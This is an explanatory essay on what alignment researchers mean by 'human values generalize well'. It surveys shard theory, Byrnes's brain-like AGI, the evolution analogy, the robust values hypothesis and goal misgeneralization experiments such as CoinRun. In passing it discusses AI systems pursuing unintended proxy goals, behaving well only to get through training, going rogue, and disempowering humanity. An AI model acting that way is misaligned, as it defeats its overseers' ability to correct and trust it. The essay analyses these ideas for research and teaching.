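# What It Means to Say That Human Values Generalize Well

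## Where the claim comes from

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of them hold that human values generalize well, meaning roughly that people keep caring about much the same things even when their circumstances become very different from those in which they learned to care. They draw conclusions from this about how to build safe AI. Other researchers think that human values generalize less well than this, or that the human case has little bearing on machines. The debate has run since about 2021, more in long posts on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum than in academic journals, and much of it concerns how the human brain learns.

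Suppose a woman is kind to her friends and neighbours. She lends them money, sits with them when they are ill, and would be ashamed to cheat them. She then gains abilities that no human being has had. For example, she can think thousands of times faster than anyone else, and nobody can stop her or find out what she has done. Her kindness might reach more people, because helping is now so easy for her. It might fade, if it depended on her needing her neighbours. She might also stay devoted to them but remake their lives in ways they would hate. To claim that her values generalize well is to say that some of these outcomes are unlikely, but people who use the phrase do not always have the same ones in mind.

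Alignment researchers are interested in such a person because humans are the one known case of general intelligences that come to care about each other. Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, gave two reasons for studying how this happens when Daniel Filan interviewed him in 2023 for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The modest reason is that anyone who wants an AI to respect human values needs to know what those values are. The more ambitious one is that the best way to align an AI may be to let it form values by the same underlying process that forms them in people. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible surface better than any copyist could, but a copyist working in paint also roughly reproduces the texture and smell, which the photographer never thought to record. Pope prefers the copyist's approach because he worries about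 the part of human values that nobody has thought to write down. Filan objected that a good camera is much easier to get than skill at painting. Pope agreed that the comparison fails there, because he sees no working alternative to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that could serve as the camera.

All this assumes that human values are worth copying. If the neighbour would not stay kind with her new abilities, an AI that became kind the way she did might not either.

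### Values, rewards and new situations

A *value* here means a lasting disposition to care about something and let it guide one's choices. A single kind act is not a value, and people who value kindness sometimes act unkindly.

*Reward* is a more technical term. It comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by a high number. The number is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. Many researchers in this debate think the brain does something similar. Steven Byrnes, who uses neuroscience to work on AI safety, stresses in *Social drives 1* that reward in this sense is always a signal inside the brain, never an object outside it. Eating cheese will probably cause several reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. What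 someone values can therefore differ from what sets off the signal.

Learning *within a lifetime* means every change that experience makes in one brain between birth and death. Evolution also shapes brains, but it does so by changing which genes are common over many generations. Much of the confusion described below comes from failing to distinguish the two.

*Generalization* is how something learned in one set of situations applies to new ones. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which something was learned and those in which it is used. The name comes from treating training examples as draws from a probability distribution. The neighbour's new abilities are a very large distribution shift.

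Past performance doesn't settle what will happen after such a shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as the selection of one function from a large family according to its score on the training data. Two functions may score equally well on that data and still differ on new data. Which one training selects depends on the learning method's tendencies, called inductive biases, and on chance, such as the random numbers from which a network starts. The same doubt applies to kindness. A person who has learned to "help people" would act nearly the same on an ordinary street as one who has learned to "help people who could make trouble for me", and years of watching her there may not reveal which she has learned.

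### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a small experiment that shows what can go wrong. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training it was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Its competence had carried over to the new levels, but it behaved as if it had been rewarded for moving right.

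This is *goal misgeneralization*: a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. The reward function did not cause the failure, since it had rewarded the agent only for coins. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where the agent earns little of the intended reward *R* after the shift because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward *R′*. To distinguish this from a loss of ability, they compare the hypothesis that something optimizing a reward function produced the agent's path τ with the hypothesis that a device with no aim did. Each hypothesis gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible reward functions or the possible devices. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low and, on average over the agent's paths, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

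Shah and colleagues extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning and required that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. They also make clear that a system can meet their definition without representing a goal internally or desiring anything. In this literature, "pursuing a goal" describes behaviour. A value in the sense defined above is more than that, so applying findings about game-playing agents to people requires some care.

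Goal misgeneralization is not inevitable, even when a tempting proxy is available. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. In the paper's small grid-world tests, existing methods based on regret were more robust than the standard method, though they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. The situations that training covers, and the weight it gives to rare ones, therefore make a large difference. This is a problem for the neighbour example, because almost nobody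 learns kindness while holding vast power.

An agent's own actions can also cause a shift. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, so shields were worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps, which had experienced the game without monsters, did not make this mistake. Someone who gains great power is in a comparable position, because her success removes the conditions in which her habits made sense.

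### Shard theory

In 2022, Pope and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out an account of human values called *shard theory*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the theory's central claim, that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", built up by reward over a lifetime. Each influence is called a shard.

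The account starts from the idea that genes can specify little about a person's values in advance. The cortex, which does most of the brain's learning and planning, starts out with hardly any information about how to behave. Pope qualified this on AXRP, saying that genes do give the cortex some structure and specify some circuits elsewhere exactly, but that the cortex's initial structure contains little information about behaviour. Turner argues that genes also cannot wire a reward directly to a person's concept of death or of a friend, because such concepts form during life and at no predictable place among the neurons. Inborn reward therefore has to respond to simpler signals, such as sugar on the tongue.

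Meanwhile, the brain is learning to predict what its senses will deliver next, and so builds a model of the world that includes people and objects. Reward then acts on a brain that already has some version of this model. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward circuitry fires. *Credit assignment*, the process that determines which earlier activity a reward strengthens, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, along with related thoughts.

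These thoughts become stronger in situations like those in which the reward came, not everywhere, so the friend's troubles move a person when the friend is present or in mind, and much less when the person is filling out a tax return. Many such episodes produce a friendship shard, which favours plans that the person expects to be good for the friendship. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans. This is a metaphor for influence, and a shard need not be an agent with a mind of its own. Many shards may be active at once, and the person's choice reflects their combined influence.

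The last step matters most for generalization. Because the concept active when the reward arrived was a concept of the friend, the person ends up caring about the friend rather than the smile or the reward signal. If the person were offered a drug that would activate the same circuitry while the friend came to harm, the friendship shard would count against taking it. On this account, a crude signal can produce a value that refers to something in the world, and that value can keep guiding choices when the signal is absent.

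Pope adds that human values consist partly in which plans come to mind and partly in how people rank those plans. When asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although the explosion would also get her out.

Heredity is a difficulty for shard theory, which attributes so much to learning. In twin studies, genes account for part of the variation in people's attitudes, including political ones. Defenders of the theory reply that genes could have this effect by altering general settings of the learning process, without coding for any attitude. This reply is coherent, but it leaves open which settings would produce which attitudes. Pope and Turner also stated their theory in prose, without a mathematical model that would yield exact predictions.

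### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes starts from a similar view of learning but puts more weight on the inborn part. He writes about *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns the way he thinks the brain does, by model-based reinforcement learning. Such a learner builds a model of the world, uses it to plan, and adjusts its goals and behavior in response to reward.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain in two. The *learning subsystem* consists of the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala, the cerebellum and a few other areas, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90 percent of the brain. Its learning algorithms start from random settings. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a popular account of the same division in Asterisk, compares the newborn cortex to an untrained neural network that could learn either to drive a car or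 to produce language. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is closer to a fixed set of rules produced by evolution. It supplies the reward function, among other things. For example, Byrnes says a squirrel and a human may have much the same learning machinery, but the squirrel comes to bury nuts and the human to seek status because their steering subsystems reward different things.

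In the human reward function, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, and Byrnes thinks there are dozens of other terms. Some are social, including two inborn rewards he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward comes from believing that someone you like feels good, and Approval Reward comes from believing that this person feels good about you. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that every human desire, including compassion and justice, comes directly or indirectly from the reward function.

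Byrnes's account of how a desire forms is close to shard theory. In *Social drives 1*, a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. But Byrnes adds that further learning removes the desire unless it captures a real and persistent pattern in the reward function. This raises a puzzle about absent friends. If reward came only from seeing a friend happy, the brain would soon learn that a friend out of sight does not matter.

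Byrnes gives the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that a person only has reason to believe is nearby. If the brain generalized only *after* the reward signal, in what it learned from reward, fear of the unseen spider would fade because no punishment ever followed the thought of it, and people could get rid of their fear by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also generalizes *before* the reward signal, so that believing the spider is there is enough to trigger a real negative reward. In the same way, the thought of a distant friend's suffering would hurt, and concern for that friend would persist. On this proposal, generalization happens both in the reward and in the values learned from it.

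Byrnes gives several arguments for tracing kindness to the steering subsystem. One is that if the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would make random moves forever and never develop a sense of justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. He expects the same in humans. The MuZero case supports the view that a learner of this type needs some reward, but it doesn't show which rewards made people kind, and extending the rodent findings to human morality is still a conjecture. Byrnes acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch.

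If this picture is right, the makers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function into its code. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that general intelligence does not need the usual social drives. He expects that an AGI without an equivalent of those drives would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and he considers it an unsolved problem to find code that would prevent this.

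### Two analogies

Both accounts use human beings as a model of how training produces goals. An older argument does too, but it leads many people to expect poor generalization. Readers often confuse it with these accounts.

The *evolution analogy* compares AI training with natural selection, with genetic fitness as the target and the human species as the trained system. Ancestors who liked sex and loved their children tended to leave more descendants, so selection favoured those inclinations. Then people invented contraception, and many now use it knowing how it affects their number of descendants. People stayed competent in the new circumstances, but behaviour that had once served fitness no longer did. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, giving food and love as examples of proxy goals that people care about more than maximizing their descendants. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*,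 a forum post critical of the argument, reduces it to three steps: evolution is like the loss function on which developers train a model (a score that training pushes down); humans do not want to minimize that loss; so AIs will not want to minimize theirs.

The *lifetime analogy* compares training an AI to the learning one person does over a lifetime. Inborn reward stands for the training signal, and the adult's values stand for whatever the AI comes to care about. Under the evolution analogy, a couple's love for their adopted child misses the target, because it does nothing for their genes. Fitness is not a target in the lifetime analogy, so their love is not a miss of that kind. It is the result of rewards for closeness and care, which led them to value a particular child.

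The evolution and lifetime analogies are easy to confuse because the brain has a different role in each. Byrnes distinguishes these roles in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, using the terms "outer algorithm" and "inner algorithm". When developers train a program to play PacMan, the outer algorithm does the learning and edits the inner algorithm, which plays the game. In the evolution analogy, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the whole brain, including its capacity to learn, is the inner one. In the lifetime analogy, the outer algorithm is the brain's own learning process, and the inner one is the habits and values that a person acquires.

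Those who expect advanced AI to escape its makers' intentions have relied mainly on an analogy with evolution. One example is the argument for a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a sudden leap in AI capabilities that alignment does not keep up with. As Pope describes it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the argument is that evolution built human minds, whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could have increased them, and that an AI's abilities may likewise grow faster than its training could increase them. Pope rejects this inference, and shard theorists in general rely on the lifetime analogy. Which analogy is better evidence depends on what one compares human values with.

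Byrnes also relies on the lifetime analogy, but he includes evolution in it as the counterpart of the AI's programmers. Natural selection set the reward function, and each person learns from it within a lifetime. The taste receptors and drives that natural selection produced suited the foods available to early humans, but they now draw people to ice cream and cola. Similarly, a reward function that programmers write for one environment could lead a capable learner to do things they didn't expect in another.

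## Four claims made in the same words

"Human values generalize well" is an incomplete claim, just as "the bridge is strong enough" is incomplete without a specified load. The full claim is that the values of *these people*, under *this change*, meet *this standard* more often than *this baseline* does. The standard includes both the criterion for counting a value as preserved and the person who applies it. The baseline is whatever the speaker is comparing human values with.

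Two people can agree on the short sentence while filling in the blanks differently. Suppose they are discussing the kind neighbour who gains extraordinary abilities. The first person has in mind this particular neighbour, who was unusually kind to begin with, and imagines that she inherits a fortune. This person thinks her values have survived if nobody in the town gets hurt, and may be comparing her with the CoinRun agent, which generally ran past the coin once the researchers moved it. The second person has in mind an average adult who comes to think thousands of times faster than anyone else. This person thinks the townspeople must also be glad of what she does to the town, and may be comparing her with a perfect guardian.

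Some notation makes the claims easier to compare. Let g(P, C, S) be the share of the minds in group P whose values still meet standard S after change C. The full form then becomes

g(P, C, S) > g(B, C, S),

where B is the baseline group. Researchers in this debate seldom assert the whole inequality. Some assert only that g is above zero, and others that it is close to one. Others make a claim about AI systems and use people only as evidence for it.

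### Existence

In 2022, Turner and Pope argued that alignment researchers were neglecting the best evidence they had. Turner's example was an old exercise in the field, designing an AI that wants to make as many diamonds as possible. Diamond has a precise physical definition, so the exercise seemed to set aside the problem of saying what people value and leave only the problem of getting a machine to value a particular thing. The proposed solutions started from AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a perfect learner. Turner granted that these ideas had some evidence behind them, but not nearly enough to single out anything so specific. Some people, however, do care about diamonds. A process in their brains led them to care, and that process has a true explanation even if nobody knows it yet.

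The same goes for people who care about a dog or a friend. Turner imagines an alien who reports that its people have trained computers made of protein, some of which ended up with human values. Any sensible researcher would want to know how the aliens did it, without first demanding proof that the method works for more intelligent machines. Human brains are computers made of protein too. Turner concedes that evolution, unlike the aliens, was not trying to produce human values, but he thinks his point still holds.

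In the notation above, the existence claim is that g is greater than zero when P is human beings and C is only the changes of an ordinary life. It is mainly advice about what to study. Turner rejects the inference that because alignment "works well" for dogs and people, it may also work for slightly superhuman minds. He wants to understand the process well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, and then to adjust the process so that the AI presses green buttons instead. A supporter of Byrnes, writing in Asterisk, similarly expects some of the most useful ideas about alignment to come from studying how the brain's steering subsystem trains its learning subsystem.

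Few people reject the existence claim outright, but they can dispute what counts as meeting it. Sceptics have replied to Turner that they know nobody who values diamonds as chemistry defines them. Someone who buys a diamond ring may want the status it brings, and might be just as happy with another stone if fashions changed. Turner later called the crisp definition of diamond a red herring. A parent's love for a child is a safer example, since few parents would accept a substitute.

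A more practical worry is that the claim may be true but useless. Long before anyone knew how to extract nuclear energy, a physicist could have said truthfully that there was a wealth of it. Turner grants that the way humans form values may be too complicated to learn from, but he considers the evidence for this surprisingly weak. He proposes returning to the question after each major discovery about how neural networks learn.

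### Frequency

Pope made a much stronger claim in an online discussion about approaches to alignment. He said the vast majority of people would not destroy the world even with unlimited, unopposed power to enact their preferences. By "destroy" he meant transforming the world in a way that leaves no existing humans alive. This is about as extreme as a change in power can be, and g has to be close to one. His claim was about individuals, not civilizations, and he thought over 95 percent of them would not destroy the world even on an estimate he considered too pessimistic.

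A critic in the same discussion gave far better than even odds that the result would be "utterly catastrophic". This conflicts with Pope's claim less than it seems to, because the two assumed different conditions and used different standards. Pope specified unlimited power, and the critic added superhuman intelligence and the ability to keep modifying oneself. A tyrant who kept everyone alive in misery would pass Pope's test, but the critic pointed out that some people would consider such a future worse than extinction. The critic also expected much of the destruction to be a side effect or a mistake, and ending the world by accident would be a failure of ability rather than values.

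A real disagreement remains after these differences are set aside. Pope answered the point about self-modification by saying that most people would refuse a pill that would turn them into murderers, and that an AI with good values would likewise not modify itself until it was confident of keeping those values. The critic was less sure that a powerful mind would always know what a modification would do to it. Nobody has ever held this kind of power, so both were extrapolating from people who need other people's cooperation.

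### Comparison

The comparison claim is that human-style learning produces values that generalize better than those produced by some other process. People who make this claim are comparing ways of building AI, so P and B are both groups of machines.

Pope's proposal to copy the process behind human values depends on this kind of claim. In his interview with Filan, he connected it with an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that a future could lose nearly all its worth if a single value were left out. Yudkowsky's example was boredom. A machine that cared about everything people care about except variety might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Pope thinks that a machine that learned its values as people do, like the copyist in his painting analogy, would probably get such overlooked values at least partly right.

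Filan then suggested an alternative, a hypothetical procedure that would pull a partly trained AI towards whatever people want. The people would still be there, with all of their desires, so this procedure might be less likely to leave something out. Pope replied that he doubts any such procedure exists. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, for example, was rewarded in training for predicting text, but he said that predicting text well is not its goal, insofar as it has goals at all. In his view, goals are products of a learning process, and nobody should assume that designers can aim that process at any target they like.

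This reply weakens the comparison claim even if it is correct. If the rival does not exist, human-style learning wins by default, which is no evidence about how well the resulting values generalize. The way companies already train language models is a natural substitute for the rival. But Pope also told Filan that this training resembles human learning, because both consist mostly of predicting incoming data, with a relatively small amount of reward to direct the result. He welcomed a new method that applied feedback about human preferences throughout a model's early training instead of only at the end. Closer resemblance between language model training and human learning leaves less to compare. The comparison claim is informative only if someone names an alternative that engineers could build and that differs from human learning in a way that matters.

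The winner also depends on the standard. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like to be safe. They have to produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually meets an input that gives it an opportunity to go rogue. He admits that this does not address every standard concern, such as an AI finding a route to a harmful goal that its scruples don't block, or behaving well only to get through training. Still, his standard could reverse the ranking, because a strange but reliable assistant might pass it, while a warm and human-like AI that took over the world for everyone's benefit would fail.

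### The conditional argument

Byrnes gives a different argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If humans can do things that ultimately lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. If humans can't, we are doomed whatever we build. A researcher therefore loses nothing by assuming that humans can, since the assumption is wrong only if no choice would have helped.

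The second half of this argument is hard to fault, because "things humans can do" includes building any machine. A sceptic who thinks people are too flawed to run the future but could build something better accepts that humans can do something that leads to a good future.

The first half is a weaker claim, because it concerns only what is possible, and Byrnes needs only some humans to be capable of good, not most. Much also depends on what "sufficiently" means. If it means "alike in every respect that affects the outcome", the statement is true almost by definition, and the hard part is finding out which respects those are. If it means "having the same inborn drives", the statement may well be false. Byrnes warns against copying human instincts slavishly. People have always had those instincts while growing up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might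 lead to different behaviour in an AGI. Humans would also presumably bring about a good future together, with power spread among many people, whereas Byrnes assumes a world in which a single superintelligence could disempower everyone. He rightly treats whether kindness would survive such an imbalance as a separate question.

Byrnes also doesn't want an exact copy. Sympathy Reward comes from a friend's good feelings in general, and Approval Reward from a friend's good feelings about oneself. He thinks people have mirror-image rewards for dealing with enemies. *Schadenfreude Reward* makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and *Provocation Reward* makes people want to pick fights. He would leave both out of an AGI. But he adds that the brain may register other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, so an AGI that lacked a major human emotion might misread people who have it. Its makers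 might therefore have to keep some spite at a very low level, or only during training. Each such improvement makes the AGI less like humans, the only minds known to have formed human values, so the argument depends more on Byrnes's theory of how the drives work and less on the fact that humans exist.

Byrnes also distinguishes among humans at the end of the same post, where he says it is equally clear that "some humans are helping, while others are making the problem worse". He therefore plans to study how differences in the strength of people's inborn drives lead to different adult personalities. His current favourite target is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would think about the dangers of superintelligence and tell people its conclusions whether or not they wanted to hear them. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes every other plan even less. In a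 comment on another of his posts, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he hoped he had not implied that an AGI with Approval Reward would definitely solve the problem.

Byrnes can hold all this without believing that human-style learning is the best method available. He thinks one advantage of following a human template is that people know from experience how humans go wrong. But in a dialogue he wrote between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist says it would be quite surprising if the best plan for aligning AGI imitated biology.

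### A broad basin

A fifth claim is stronger than any of these. According to the *robust values hypothesis*, a core of good human values lies at the centre of a "broad basin of attraction". Proponents mean that an AI whose values merely came close to the core would still be safe, even if it pursued those values with great power. They also mean that the core is a natural concept that most efficient learners would pick up while learning about the world, so training would tend towards it.

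The phrase "basin of attraction" comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time, where it means the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Proponents of the hypothesis usually make a claim about *tolerance* instead. If v\* is the good values and d(v, v\*) is the distance of some other values v from them, the claim is that there is a large radius r such that any v with d(v, v\*) ≤ r is safe to optimize. A claim about *attraction* would be that an AI starting at v₀ passes through v₁, v₂ and so on as it learns and reflects, and that this sequence approaches v\*. Neither claim implies the other, because an AI could start with tolerable values and drift away from them, or start with dangerous ones and improve.

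Even the tolerance claim depends on how one measures distance between values, and there is no agreed way to do that. Critics add that there may be many basins, most of them bad. Proponents answer that training is more likely to end in a good basin, because good values are easier to learn than most alternatives. This answer depends on evidence that good values are easy to adopt as well as easy to learn, since a con artist can learn what his victims care about without coming to care about it himself.

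Nate Soares sets out a version of the basin view in *Niceness is unnatural* before rejecting it. On this view, a young mind that grows up among other agents and is rewarded for treating them well will often come to care about them. One piece of evidence for this is that sociopathy has not spread through the human population. People are good at spotting those who make deals without caring about the other party, so such individuals do worse. Soares accepts that caring about others is an advantage among humans but doubts that a very different mind would develop it.

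The basin hypothesis fits awkwardly with Pope's reason for copying human learning. If the basin is very broad, leaving out something like boredom would do little harm, so the copy would be less necessary. But a rough copy would also miss a very narrow basin. The *value fragility* thesis holds that the basin is narrow, so that optimizing hard for slightly wrong values yields a world that is almost worthless by the right ones. Pope's proposal makes most sense between these extremes, where missing a value altogether is fatal but getting it partly right is good enough. He told Filan that he hopes to get "close enough" on the dimensions nobody has thought of.

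The table fills in the blanks for all five claims.

| Claim | Whose values | Change | Standard | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (Turner and Pope) | Some people's | The changes of an ordinary life | They care about something in the world, such as a friend or a dog | None; one case is enough |
| Frequency (Pope) | Most individual people's | Unlimited power, with nobody able to resist | Some of the existing humans remain alive | None; g has to be near one |
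| Comparison (Pope, in the interview with Filan) | Those of AIs that learn as people do | Use outside the situations of training | The AI shares human values, including those nobody wrote down | AIs made by another process, often unnamed |
| Conditional (Byrnes) | Those of sufficiently human-like AGIs | Superhuman ability, in a mind without a human upbringing | A good future is possible | Humans, who may or may not be capable of one |
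| Robust values hypothesis | Those of any mind near the good values | Very strong optimization | Fully informed people would be happy with the result, or at least no existential catastrophe follows | The narrow target of value fragility |

### What follows from what

Some people have given a kidney to a stranger, which proves that human brains can produce such generosity but does not show how many people would do the same. Inferring frequency from existence is even harder in this debate because the circumstances also differ. Turner and Pope's examples are of people living ordinary lives, whereas Pope's frequency claim is about people with unlimited power.

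A claim about frequency does not imply a comparative claim either. Suppose that nine in ten people would leave humanity alive if they had unlimited power. They would be doing worse than a training method that succeeded 99 times in 100, but better than one that succeeded half the time. The figure also describes people, while the comparison is between kinds of AI, and an AI that learned somewhat as people do might do better or worse than they would. Nor does the comparative claim imply the claim about frequency, since the best available method may still usually fail. Byrnes expects roughly this of the method he favours.

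The conditional argument relies on a weaker claim than either of these, because the makers of an AGI could try to imitate unusually good people. If only one person in ten thousand would use vast power well, that person's brain would still be worth understanding. But the makers would have to know what made that person different, and the existence claim implies only that there is an answer.

A critic can therefore refute one claim without refuting the others. A historian who proved that most rulers with unchecked power turned cruel would weaken the frequency claim, but a few decent rulers would be enough to support the existence claim. An engineer who built a dependable assistant with no human-like drives would refute only the comparison claim. A neuroscientist might find that kindness depends on dozens of inborn circuits that work properly only in a human body. People would be just as kind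 as before, but a "sufficiently human-like" AGI would be much harder to build.

Defenders can make the reverse mistake and answer an attack on one claim with evidence for another. If a critic says that people rarely care about those much weaker than themselves, a defender might point to vegans, some of whom give up a great deal for the sake of animals. Vegans are good evidence against the claim that nobody cares about the powerless, but not against the claim that few people do.

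### Birds and aircraft

A common objection to the existence claim is that the mechanisms that make people care about each other, such as having roughly equal power, would not work for a superintelligence. Pope replied with his best-known defence of studying humans, an analogy with flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamic principles behind bird flight made it possible to build machines that lift far more. Until someone knows exactly why some people come to care about others, and why some come to care about animals, nobody can say that the process could not be adapted.

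The analogy refutes two arguments. One is that human kindness has limits, so any machine based on it must have the same limits. The other is that AGIs cannot acquire empathy because they will not undergo the evolution that gave it to people. The Wright brothers could build an aircraft once they understood how a wing works, without repeating the evolution of birds.

The analogy is less successful as a reason for optimism. If critics can't conclude that the mechanism will fail at higher levels of intelligence because nobody understands it, defenders can't conclude that it will work either. Critics have also pointed out that nobody has the kind of complete mechanical explanation Pope asks for about anything in human psychology. The analogy also benefits from hindsight, since Pope could choose flight because everyone knows that people eventually built working aircraft. And although a bird is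 evidence that flight is possible, it isn't evidence of how often aircraft will crash, which matters more to a passenger.

Soares offers a rival analogy in *Niceness is unnatural*. When horses were the best vehicles, someone who knew a great deal about biology and nothing about engineering might have expected every powerful vehicle to be soft and to taste good when cooked. Cars do what horses did, but they do not taste good, because the taste came from how horses are made and had nothing to do with transport. Soares thinks kindness is more like the taste of horse, while Pope treats it as something like lift, a principle that engineers could extract and use on a larger scale.

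He has two main reasons. The first is that kindness helped human ancestors form alliances and earn trust, but an agent could do that in other ways, such as keeping a reputation for honesty, making its reasoning easy to inspect, or merging with its allies. The second is that people probably understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why another person's pain hurts. An AI might model humans in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself, in which case their pain would not hurt it.

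Neither reason refutes the existence claim. If Soares is right, a true explanation of how people become kind still exists, but it is full of details that an engineer would have to reproduce. He also doesn't establish that those details are essential. He presents shared machinery as a plausible hypothesis, and if it is correct, an engineer could try building an AI that models people and itself in the same format. Researchers could test this without first settling whether kindness is like lift or like taste.

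The history of flight also suggests how much must be learned before such a test could succeed. Wilbur Wright concluded that birds roll to one side by changing the angle of their wingtips. Other inventors, thinking of ships, expected a flying machine to stay level and turn with a rudder. The brothers wanted the same effect as the bird without copying its anatomy. They found a way when Wilbur idly twisted a long cardboard box in their bicycle shop and saw that a pair of wings could twist like that. People still disagree about how much the brothers learned from birds, but Wilbur knew which effect he was looking for before he picked up the box, and he could tell within seconds of take-off whether he had it.

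## What it is for a value, rather than a behaviour, to generalize

We can't observe a person's values directly, and behaviour is an uncertain guide to them because either can carry over to a new situation without the other. The CoinRun agent kept running right in the new levels, but any tendency to go for the coin did not carry over. Conversely, a mother who spoon-feeds her son when he is one but not when he is thirty may love him just as much.

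Anyone who claims that a value held up in new circumstances therefore has to say what held up. There are at least four possible answers, and one person's story can include all of them.

### The honest clerk

A clerk in a town's building office has kept accurate records for ten years, including records of her own mistakes. The town promotes her to a job handling large contracts. After a year she still cares about getting records right, so her honesty has *persisted*.

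She now also has to summarize safety inspections for the council, which she has never done before. She notices that a summary with no false sentences can still mislead if it leaves out a failed test. Nobody taught her a rule about this, but she decides that leaving the test out would be dishonest, and includes it. Her honesty has *extended* to a new kind of case.

Then a builder offers her £20,000 to omit a failed test from the next summary. She recognizes that this would be lying and turns him down twice, so her honesty has *kept its force* against temptation. It would have weakened just when she needed it if she had told herself that every summary omits something and that this wasn't really lying. She is short of money, though, and when he asks a third time, she says yes. She still believes that honesty matters, and she is ashamed, but she did not *act on* that belief.

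Some notation helps to separate the last two. Let h(s) be the weight that honesty has in her decision in situation s, and t(s) the combined weight of everything that pulls the other way. Her honesty persists if h stays above zero in familiar situations as the years pass. It extends if h(s) is above zero in a new kind of situation. It keeps its force if h(s) does not fall merely because t(s) has risen. And she acts on it, leaving aside ignorance and inability, when

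h(s) > t(s).

The bribe tempted her more than anything had before, so she could have taken it even if her honesty was as strong as on her first day at work. Nobody had a reason to bribe her in her old job, so her ten years of accurate records there show only that her honesty outweighed that job's small temptations.

We have no numbers for the strength of motives, and motives may not add up as neatly as the inequality assumes. But the inequality shows why conduct can make a value look stronger or weaker than it is. A colleague who turns down the same £20,000 may care less about honesty than the clerk does, but be richer or more afraid of prison.

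Alignment researchers' claims about human values require different items on this list. Turner's existence claim requires little more than persistence, as when people go on caring about a friend or a dog. Pope's frequency claim is about what people would do, so it requires their concern for others to outweigh their competing motives. Someone who never stopped caring about humanity but still gave in to other motives would be evidence against Pope's claim.

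If the clerk's belief that honesty matters had never affected her choices, it would not be a value. But it did affect them until the lunch, and probably did again the next morning. One lapse doesn't turn a value into an opinion, though enough lapses might.

### Triggers and rankings

Whether the clerk's values changed when she took the money depends on what a value is. In shard theory, her honesty is an influence on her decisions that certain situations trigger. She developed it while working with ledgers and with colleagues who thanked her for catching errors. At lunch, the builder is friendly, asks about her daughter's school fees, and never uses the word "record". The setting triggers her concern for her daughter much more strongly than her honesty. Back at her desk, her honesty is the stronger influence, and she feels ashamed. On this account, the same values can lead her to act honestly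 at her desk and dishonestly at the restaurant, so nothing about her need have changed between the two.

Her set of values persisted, but her honesty had too little influence at lunch to stop her. A shard theorist can consistently say both, and someone who hears only that the values persisted may be too reassured about her honesty.

Economists, and many AI researchers, instead model an agent's values as a ranking of outcomes that stays the same wherever the agent is. Suppose the clerk, at her desk, ranks an accurate summary and no money above a misleading summary and £20,000. On this model, she should rank them the same way at lunch. Taking the bribe is then a failure, because either her ranking did not last or she acted against it. People who define preferences by choices would go further and say that she never had this ranking, and that nobody could tell during her ten years without a bribe.

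Either theory can fit any conduct if its defenders may adjust it afterwards. A shard theorist can always suppose a trigger that nobody noticed. A defender of rankings can count a misleading summary in the month when school fees are due as a different outcome from one in any other month, so that the clerk followed a single ranking all along. Anyone who claims that a value generalizes therefore has to say in advance which differences between situations may change the person's conduct.

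### Local and global traits

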